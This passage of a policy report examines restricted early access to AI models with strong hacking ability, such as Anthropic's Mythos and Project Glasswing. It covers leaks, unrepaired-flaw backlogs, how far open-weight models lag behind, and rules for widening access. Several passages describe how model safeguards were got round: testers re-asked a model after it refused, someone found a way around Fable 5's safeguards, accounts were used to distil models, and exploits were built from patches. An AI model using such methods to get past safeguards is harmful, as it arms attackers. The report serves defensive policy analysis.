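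It is unclear whether Anthropic had detected the group through its own monitoring before a journalist asked about it. An intruder using a contractor's valid login is harder to spot than a stranger because the login can look normal. But the group apparently had about two weeks with a model that Anthropic was giving to only about fifty organisations. If nobody noticed, the monitoring was weak when the restriction was supposed to matter most.

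David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in. That is a guess, and the incident doesn't directly support it, since the group had inside help. His point about numbers is stronger, because the risk of a leak depends on how many people and suppliers can reach the model, even if only fifty trusted organisations are on the list.

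Certification checks on partners would not have stopped the incident, because the weak point was at one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer has to apply the same rules to its contractors as to its customers, and should be able to list every account with access to the restricted model.

### Two earlier leaks from trusted groups

Security companies have shared dangerous information and tools with selected partners for years, and some of it has escaped.

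Microsoft's Active Protections Program, set up in 2008, gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the patches come out, so that their own products can block attacks from the first day. Differential access is meant to provide the same kind of head start, though Microsoft's usually lasts days, not months.

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Within days, code for triggering the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognised data from the original private report in it. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese member of the programme, and expelled the firm in May for breaking its confidentiality agreement, but the code had already been public for weeks.

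The programme came under suspicion again in July 2025, when attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the company released its July patches. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but there is no public proof that one did. In August, the company stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries, such as China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now get a written description instead, when the patch is released.

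That change resembles moving a member down a tier. It is fairer to honest firms than expulsion, and it limits what a leak can contain. But customers of the affected firms get protection later, even if those firms did nothing wrong.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that penetration testers use to imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its owner, the American company Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the licence checks and shared the cracked versions. Microsoft linked ransomware groups that used them to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

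Fortra couldn't withdraw those copies. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, got a US court order against the servers criminals used to run the copies. A police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took down another 593 servers in June 2024. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The campaign seems to have worked quite well, but it began more than a decade after the product went on sale.

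A hosted AI model has an advantage over Cobalt Strike, because customers never receive a copy they could crack. But a member who gets a description of an unfixed flaw from the model can pass it on, just as the Chinese firm in Microsoft's programme did.

### The chance of a leak as a programme grows

Each new partner adds a little risk, and small risks add up quickly. If each partner has a probability p of leaking access over some period, and the partners' leaks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one leak among n partners is:

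1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is:

| Partners | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number of partners that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 120 | 70% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |

On these assumptions, a leak would go from somewhat unlikely to very likely as Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200. Keeping the total chance of a leak at 10% with 200 partners would require each partner's risk to be about 1 in 1,900, which would be hard for any company with thousands of staff to achieve.

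The chance of a leak depends as much on the length of the period as on the number of partners. If each partner's 1% risk is monthly, 50 partners have a 95% chance of at least one leak within six months. A developer that expects its head start to last half a year should plan for a leak, even with a short list of partners.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because partners buy from the same cloud companies, use the same login software and hire the same contractors. One flaw could expose many of them together. Suppose each of 200 partners has a 0.5% risk of its own, and a supplier they all share has a 0.5% chance of exposing everyone. Each partner's total risk is still about 1%, but the chance of at least one leak falls from 87% to 63%. But there is also a 1 in 200 chance that all 200 leak at once, which would be practically impossible if their risks were separate.

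The risk also differs between partners. If a developer starts with the most secure companies, later partners will be less secure on average, so the real risk may grow faster than the table indicates. Attackers can also choose which partner to target, so a spy agency that fails to get in through a bank can try another, using any public announcement of partners to find targets.

Giving more defenders access increases the benefit as well as the risk of a leak, and a leak through one account may do little damage if the developer catches it within an hour. The risk of leaks is therefore not a good argument for keeping every programme small.

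The damage from a leak depends heavily on what leaks. Someone with stolen access still has to send each request to the developer's computers, where filters and usage limits apply, and the developer can end the intrusion by closing the account. Someone who steals the model itself can use it as freely as an open-weight model.

Stolen access can still have lasting effects, because the developer can't take back answers the model has already given. Sixteen days passed between the launch of Mythos Preview and Fortune's report. In that time, a model working at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed in AISI's tests could take over about 25 simulated company networks one after another, or many more with several copies working at once. However, GPT-6.2 Astra is a later and probably stronger model than Mythos Preview. An intruder could also spend the time collecting exploits and use them months after losing the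 account.

After closing a stolen account, a developer should find out what the intruder asked for and warn the makers of the software involved. It can do this only if it or the customer has kept the logs.

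## Turning access into repaired software

Early access makes systems safer only if defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. By late 2026, Project Glasswing had found far more flaws than were known to have been repaired.

### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Most of the ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic announced in May were in its partners' own software. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical, the top two severity levels.

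Some companies fixed what they found. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. But Anthropic gave no total for its partners' repairs, and outsiders can't count them. Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw in its own product and patch it without telling anyone, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

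The public record is much better for open-source code, which Anthropic scans itself. Its disclosure dashboard shows how many flaws reach each stage (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, includes an earlier version of the count (Coopersmith, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
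| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate covers only the sixth of the findings they had checked, and it includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through this check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, often because they had asked for everything.

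Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That figure is a little unfair to them, since about half the reports went out after early September. But even if all 629 patches were for the earlier half, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of those flaws.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counts 217 repairs, the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, because it includes patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Garrity has separately found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of the harsh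 tone, but the main complaint holds with either number.

Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. This is weak evidence, since we'd expect a low number whether Glasswing was working or the flaws had never mattered much. Attackers ignore most published flaws, and a flaw is less useful to them if the maintainer fixes it before announcing it.

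None of these figures cover OpenAI's members. OpenAI's partners have announced products that defenders can buy, but these don't show how many flaws defenders have repaired.

The fastest repairs in Anthropic's figures came from customers using a model that wasn't restricted. In the three weeks after the company released Claude Security, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. Open-source maintainers have been patching about 23 a week. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix. Still, the difference suggests that the speed of repair depends more on who owns the code than on which model found the flaw.

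### Five steps from a report to a safe machine

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, open-source software that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, the files that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site could look real. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched it. Protecting users from a flaw like this takes five steps.

Someone first has to confirm the report by reproducing the problem, judging how serious it is and checking whether a fix already exists, and then write to the maintainer. Anthropic uses six security firms for this, but it still holds many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

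The maintainer then has to **write a fix**. For wolfSSL, the fix had to reject forged certificates while still accepting real ones. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Models can shorten this step, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches.

The fix then needs **testing**, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. The maintainer checks that it doesn't break other functions. The organisations that use the software often have to test it again, since only they know what else runs on their machines. Both tests are still needed even if a model writes the patch in a minute.

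**Shipping** can take several releases. When wolfSSL publishes a new version, a company that builds the library into its routers or cameras has to issue its own update. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. To limit this risk, researchers usually keep the details private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

Finally, somebody has to **install the patch**. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to findings by the credit-rating company Moody's, reported in Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes.

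Mozilla did well partly because it controls most of these steps. It employs the people who check and fix Firefox, and the browser normally updates itself. For wolfSSL, the work passes through a security firm, a maintainer, thousands of product makers and then their customers, and any of them can delay it.

### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that is built into a huge range of products. In May, Stenberg described spending hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and ending up with one low-severity flaw, according to Cornelißen. By November, curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg had published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low-severity flaws and nine hadn't been assessed yet.

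That is far worse than the 94% accuracy on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures probably measure different things. Outside firms check the findings behind the 94%, while VulnCheck links the curl reports to a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers. curl is also only one project, and it may have fewer real flaws left to find because it has been well examined.

The newer service is Anthropic's Open Source Security Scanner, which began in October. Maintainers ask for a scan and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic introduced it because its own reviewers couldn't keep up. It said at the time that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The dashboard's lower figure of 3,225 was presumably counted differently. A project with paid staff may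 prefer this service because it gets all the results sooner, but a volunteer has to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have done.

Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. curl has since changed its rules because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. From 26 October, it accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves it from handling them confidentially, but lets attackers read about the flaws before they are fixed.

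Improving bug reports might help more than sending more of them. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding and attaches proof before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The fix rate is self-reported and the sample is small, but it suggests that many maintainers will act on a report they can trust.

Companies can also help maintainers with repairs. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Red Hat, the IBM subsidiary that sells a version of Linux, has repaired 400 open-source flaws through the project. Credits from Anthropic's open-source fund can pay for a model to draft patches, but volunteers with little spare time still have to review them.

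### How a backlog grows

Suppose a group of maintainers has B unrepaired flaws, repairs r a week and hears about f new ones a week. After t weeks, the number left is:

B + (f − r) × t

With 10,000 flaws, 400 repairs a week and no new discoveries, the group finishes in 25 weeks. That would fit roughly into a six-month head start. New discoveries change the result a great deal:

| Situation | Repairs a week | New flaws a week | Left after 20 weeks | Time to clear |
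|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new flaws | 400 | 0 | 2,000 | 25 weeks |
| Scanning continues | 400 | 300 | 8,000 | 100 weeks |
| False reports take up a quarter of the group's time | 300 | 300 | 10,000 | Never |
| A better model doubles the discoveries | 400 | 600 | 14,000 | Never |

In the second row, the group works as hard as in the first but needs almost two years. In the third, it repairs 300 flaws a week but makes no progress.

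Anthropic's real figures look worse than any of these. Between 22 May and 2 November, it reported about 149 flaws a week to open-source maintainers, who patched about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to 4,460. At that rate of patching, clearing them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported no more. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because some reports are false or describe flaws that maintainers have chosen not to fix. Patching may also speed up as fixes for the autumn's reports arrive.

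A group that can't repair everything should start with the worst flaws. If only a tenth of the flaws in the second row are dangerous, the group has 1,000 to repair, plus 30 new ones a week, and can clear them in under three weeks. But it has to know which ones they are. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If the group had to treat 90% of the flaws as urgent, clearing them would take 69 weeks. Accurate severity ratings could therefore improve safety more than a faster scanner would.

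Discoveries should also slow down eventually. Some Glasswing partners now check new code with Mythos Preview before they release it, which keeps flaws out of the repair queue. But old code still has undiscovered flaws, and each improved model will find more of them.

The rise in duplicate findings is a warning against letting the repair queue grow too long. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in early September and about 1,670 in early November. Garrity attributes the rise to flaws sitting unrepaired for months, which gives other people time to find them. Most of those people reported what they found, but an attacker who found the same flaw wouldn't appear in the ledger.

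### Why access alone does little for a hospital

For many trailing-edge organisations, such as hospitals and water utilities, the last step is the slowest. Their equipment is old, and they have few security staff, partly because banks pay more. They also don't own most of the software they depend on, so a hospital that used Mythos to find twelve flaws in its scanners would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix them.

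When a patch does arrive, the hospital may not be able to install it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe that patching everything is often unnecessary and disrupts hospitals and utilities, which need their systems running all day. They would prefer these organisations to patch the flaws attackers are likely to use and protect the rest by other means. For example, the hospital could move a vulnerable scanner to a separate part of its network that only a few computers can reach, and install the patch at the next scheduled maintenance.

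That requires somebody who knows what equipment the hospital owns, how it's connected and what attackers are doing. A model that finds new software flaws doesn't provide this knowledge. Faster discovery can even leave the hospital worse off, because attackers learn about weaknesses from published patches that the hospital hasn't yet installed.

Ee and Kraprayoon think such organisations have survived partly through obscurity. Skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets than a rural water company. If AI makes attacks easy, criminals can try everyone. Security companies may be slow to respond, because small organisations with unusual equipment and little money aren't attractive customers.

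### Paying for tools and people

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for what the market won't provide. Their main example is UPGRADE, a programme run by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. The programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems. Equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff work on it together, and one team is building digital twins, which are simulated copies of a hospital's systems. Staff could test on the copy whether a patch disables a ventilator before installing it on a real one.

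This research targets testing and installation, where hospitals get stuck, so it is a better use of public money than another scanner. But research programmes can easily outlast a head start of a few months. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments could get products sooner by promising to buy, for their own networks, any tool that meets a stated standard, which would give companies a reason to build one.

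Hospitals would still need people to set the tools up. One proposal is to send engineers to work inside an organisation for a while, as the software company Palantir does with its military and intelligence customers. Governments could train them through a national service scheme modelled on AmeriCorps, which places Americans in public-service jobs. OpenAI's December offer of on-site engineers for essential services is a private version of this idea. But an engineer can help only a few organisations at once, and a utility gains very little if it can't run the tool after the engineer leaves.

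Managed services avoid that problem because the supplier's staff stay in charge. One team can watch hundreds of clients' networks, decide which patches are urgent and install many of them. For a small organisation with ordinary computers, this is probably the most realistic way to benefit from AI within a year. Cost could still be an obstacle, since the supplier has to pay for the model and small clients can't pay much. Managed services also work less well for specialised machinery, which an outside firm may not understand and only the manufacturer can patch.

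The US government has also promised to help with adoption. Executive Order 14409 told CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get AI security tools. The order also asked officials to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, but not for people who repair them.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The June order's most direct measure against the backlog was a clearinghouse, a central office that would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help decide which to repair first. The Treasury had 30 days to form it with CISA and the National Security Agency. Company participation is voluntary.

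The White House announced the Gold Eagle initiative for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities on 14 July. The White House (2026) said that the initiative had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws at a "speed and scale never seen before", but gave no numbers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protecting that data matters because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract spies, as a developer's logs would.

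In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software. It takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that meet the requirements become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already used to connect people who find flaws with the people who can fix them.

This could save maintainers some time. Ten companies that scan the same library might otherwise each report the same flaw, and a maintainer would have to read all ten reports to see that they were duplicates. But Luta Security, a company that advises on vulnerability disclosure, notes that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Independent researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing to maintainers directly. Gold Eagle could also add to the number of reports maintainers receive, since CISA describes it as an additional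 source of reports "at scale", according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix anything, and nothing in its announced role gives volunteers more time to fix software. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first. That help would still be worth having, because clearing the backlog depends heavily on good priorities.

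Smaller organisations may benefit through intermediaries. WaterISAC, the group through which American water utilities share security information, takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass relevant information on to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. A utility with no security staff would at least get a short list of vulnerabilities from a group that knows its equipment.

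CISA has to do this while losing experienced people. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability response work, was due to start a new job in November after nearly six years at the agency (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Gold Eagle could show whether it is speeding up repairs by publishing how many reports it receives, how many are duplicates or false, and how long the rest take to result in a patch that users have installed.

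## Deciding when to widen access

A developer decides when to let more people use a restricted model, but it doesn't control when attackers get a similar one. Defenders lose their head start at that point, even if most of the flaws that Project Glasswing found are still unrepaired.

### What ends a head start

Rival companies can catch up within weeks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GPT-5.5 did little for criminals, because OpenAI kept it on computers it controlled and behind safeguards. A rival's model ends defenders' head start only if its safeguards are weak or missing.

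The release of an open-weight model with similar capabilities permanently ends defenders' head start, because nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards barely slowed AISI's testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, they asked again. Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

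Defenders can lose their head start the day a model is finished if someone steals it, though perhaps only over the thief. A government that stole a model might keep it secret, and defenders would go on planning as if they were still ahead.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so a copier needs accounts but not the model itself. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Ee and Kraprayoon call such copying "profoundly difficult to stop". Google says its defence is to quietly give suspected copiers worse answers. Companies could also check who their customers are, as the access programmes already do.

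Distillation may transfer hacking skill less well than other abilities, plausibly because public models refuse most requests for exploits, so a copier collects few examples of them. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit that accusation. A copier with an approved defender's account would collect many more exploits, which gives developers another reason to watch for approved users who send unusually many requests.

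### How far behind open-weight models are

In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated the open-weight lag at about eight months, based on past trends. Most other recent estimates are shorter, but they don't all measure the same thing.

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models is to look back to the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

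Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that open models have trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open and closed models can handle.

Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, possibly because the models saw the questions in training. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The eight-month figure may therefore still be reasonable for some abilities.

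Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters most for access decisions. In July AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The same comparison had shown a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's separate index of hacking tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

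The most recent evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi took over a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 never succeeded. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42.

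| Ability | Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026 | Past trends | About 8 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| General | Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can handle | 4.4 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Amazon Ergo |
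| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | Short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, December 2026 | New simulated networks | About 5 months, judging by release dates |

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights came out. Kimi's lag on hacking was therefore more than twice its 64-day lag on general ability.

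Glasswing's launch partners had a slightly longer head start because they got Mythos Preview on 7 April. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the preview, their lead over anyone using Kimi lasted at most seven months. The organisations that joined in June had a lead of about five months.

Both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed on Zero Energy, the hard network that GPT-6 Astra takes over reliably. Attackers can therefore now download a model roughly as capable as what Anthropic was restricting in June, but not one as capable as OpenAI's strongest models. Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

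A cautious developer should plan for a lag of four months, the low end of AISI's range. All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers could give defenders a longer head start by granting them access before release.

### Moonshot's attempt to limit the risk

Defenders would have more time if makers of open-weight models could remove hacking ability before publishing them. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by taking material on cyberattacks out of the training data.

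AISI's December results are for the model Moonshot released after this removal. That model still matched Mythos 5, and it refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't have to trick or modify it. Removing the material may have slightly delayed open-weight models' progress at hacking, but it didn't keep Kimi below the level Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release without safeguards.

The likely explanation is that finding flaws depends mostly on understanding code, and a company selling a programming model can't remove that ability. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on whatever material the company left out.

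A careful company can't protect the head start alone, because attackers will use whichever open-weight model suits them best. Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai, the Chinese maker of the GLM models, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How much of the head start defenders can use

Suppose the lag is eight months, a developer takes two months to vet a defender, and the defender takes another month to set up the model. That leaves five months to find flaws, repair them and install the fixes. If the lag were four months, vetting and setup would still take three, leaving only one month for this work, a fifth as much time.

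| Lag | Vetting | Setup | Left for finding, repairing and installing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 months | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2½ months |
| 4 months | None, because the developer approved the defender earlier | 1 month | 3 months |

A five-month head start for defenders might just be enough. Installing patches for exploited flaws typically takes three months, which would leave two months to find the flaws and write the patches. A one-month head start would be too short even for installation.

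Published fixes also endanger users who haven't installed them, because a model can work backwards from a fix to an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them. Open-weight models can now do this too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Defenders with only a few weeks left may therefore do better to install the patches they have than to look for more flaws.

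Developers can't do much about the lag, but they can shorten the vetting. Cutting it from two months to two weeks more than doubles the working time when the lag is four months. Approving defenders before a model exists is better still, as Anthropic did in October for existing Glasswing members, who didn't need new approval for its current models. A defender may therefore lose months to vetting only for its first restricted model.

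### Four rules for widening access

Widening access can mean admitting more vetted defenders, releasing a version with safeguards to the public, or removing the restrictions altogether. A developer could use any of four rules to decide when to take one of these steps:

| Rule | Access widens when | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | A date announced at launch arrives | Defenders can plan | Attackers may catch up earlier or later |
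| Repair target | Defenders have repaired a stated share of serious flaws | It measures what the delay is for | Defenders may never reach it |
| Parity | An open-weight model matches the restricted one on a stated test | It ends a restriction that no longer protects anyone | Waiting defenders start no earlier than attackers |
| Proven safeguards | Outside testers can't get harmful help from the public version | The public gets the model's other abilities early | The safeguards may block defensive work too |

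Z.ai used a **fixed date** for GLM-5.3, delaying release of the weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to test a model and fix a few urgent flaws, but most organisations couldn't get approval in that time.

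A **repair target** would have kept Mythos closed for years. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, and the backlog was growing. The rule also rewards slow work, because a security company in the programme keeps its advantage over competitors until the target is met.

Parity is the best test of whether a restriction is still useful, but it comes too late for deciding when to admit more defenders. AISI published its comparison 34 days after Kimi's weights came out, and defenders who applied only then would have been months behind attackers. If vetting and setup take three months and the lag may be as short as four months, the developer should invite the next group of defenders one month after launch.

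The rules would have widened access to Mythos 5 at very different times. Under a safeguards rule, Anthropic could release a public version on 9 June, as it did. A fixed four-month delay would have ended on 9 October. A parity rule would have allowed release by 4 November, while a repair rule would still not allow it, because no reasonable repair target has yet been met.

Anthropic opened applications for Mythos to security teams and individuals on 6 October, 29 days before Kimi's weights came out. An individual who applied that day, got approval in two days and needed a month to set up the model would have started work on about 8 November, four days after attackers could first download Kimi. To get even a three-month head start, they would have had to apply in early July.

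A better policy would combine the rules. The developer would announce a date for admitting the next group of vetted defenders and bring it forward if open-weight models improved faster than expected. It would release a public version once the safeguards passed outside tests, and lift the remaining restrictions only after parity. It would use repair rates to identify defenders who needed help, but wouldn't delay anyone's access because of them.

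### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June is the clearest case of using safeguards to widen access, but those safeguards were broad enough to also block much legitimate security work.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose argument Mowshowitz summarises, supports this kind of release. He thinks developers can solve the problems of powerful models only by releasing them widely, probably with overly cautious safeguards at first, and then improving those safeguards. A closed trial with fifty large companies can't show how often a filter blocks a student or a small web developer. Mowshowitz mostly agrees but expects that the strongest models will still need some limits.

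A public release also lets attackers probe the model and other developers distil it. A dispute over one way around Fable 5's safeguards soon led to a government order suspending the model. But there is no sign that the release helped open-weight developers catch up in hacking ability. Kimi took about five months to match Mythos 5, which is within the range AISI had measured before.

On the whole, the decision to release Fable 5 looks right, because the public got a much better general model while the most dangerous abilities stayed restricted. Anthropic's mistake was to wait four months after that release before taking applications in October. During that time, the public model refused defenders' work, and most defenders outside Glasswing could not apply for direct use of the model that would do it.

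### Waiting too long and opening too early

A developer never knows exactly when attackers will get similar tools on their own, so it has to weigh two possible mistakes. Widening access too early gives attackers a capability they didn't have, while waiting too long leaves honest defenders without a tool that attackers already use.

Let E be the harm from opening a month too early, W the harm from waiting a month too long, and p the probability that attackers already have an equivalent model. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if:

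(1 − p) × E > p × W

The developer should therefore open once p is greater than E / (E + W).

The right time to widen access depends on what the developer is opening. Removing all safeguards for the public too early could do great harm. If that harm (E) is four times the harm from waiting (W), the developer should wait until it is 80% sure that attackers have caught up. Admitting another thousand vetted defenders is much less risky, because the developer can still monitor them and close their accounts. If E is only a quarter of W in that case, a 20% chance that attackers have caught up is enough. These ratios are invented, but removing safeguards probably does require more certainty than admitting defenders, so vetted access should widen long before the restrictions end.

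People disagree about the size of E. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos's point is strong for the first months after an open release, but weaker once attackers have an equivalent model, because the hospital then faces the same gang with or without the release.

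For Mythos 5, p is now high. AISI's tests covered only a few networks, without human defenders, but Kimi did at least as well as Mythos 5 on those for which AISI published success rates. Little reason remains to keep any vetted defender waiting for Mythos 5. For GPT-6 Astra, p is much lower, because AISI has not reported any open-weight model taking over Zero Energy. OpenAI still has good reason to limit that model's exploit-writing to vetted users, but on AISI's estimate, the company may have only until early 2027 to admit the defenders who are still waiting.

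## The United States government's role in deciding who gets access

The US government influences when OpenAI and Anthropic widen access. In June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request. The government issued the directive and made the request before it had finished its rules for choosing trusted partners, and in mid-October it still hadn't published them.

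### April and May 2026

On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had asked AI developers to evaluate their models' safety, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's attitude toward federal demands on developers within weeks.

That same month, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, citing security and computing power. Every new partner adds to the chance of a leak. The computing concern was presumably that new members could leave less capacity for existing ones, because a hosted model runs on a limited number of machines. The objection delayed the expansion at most, since Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

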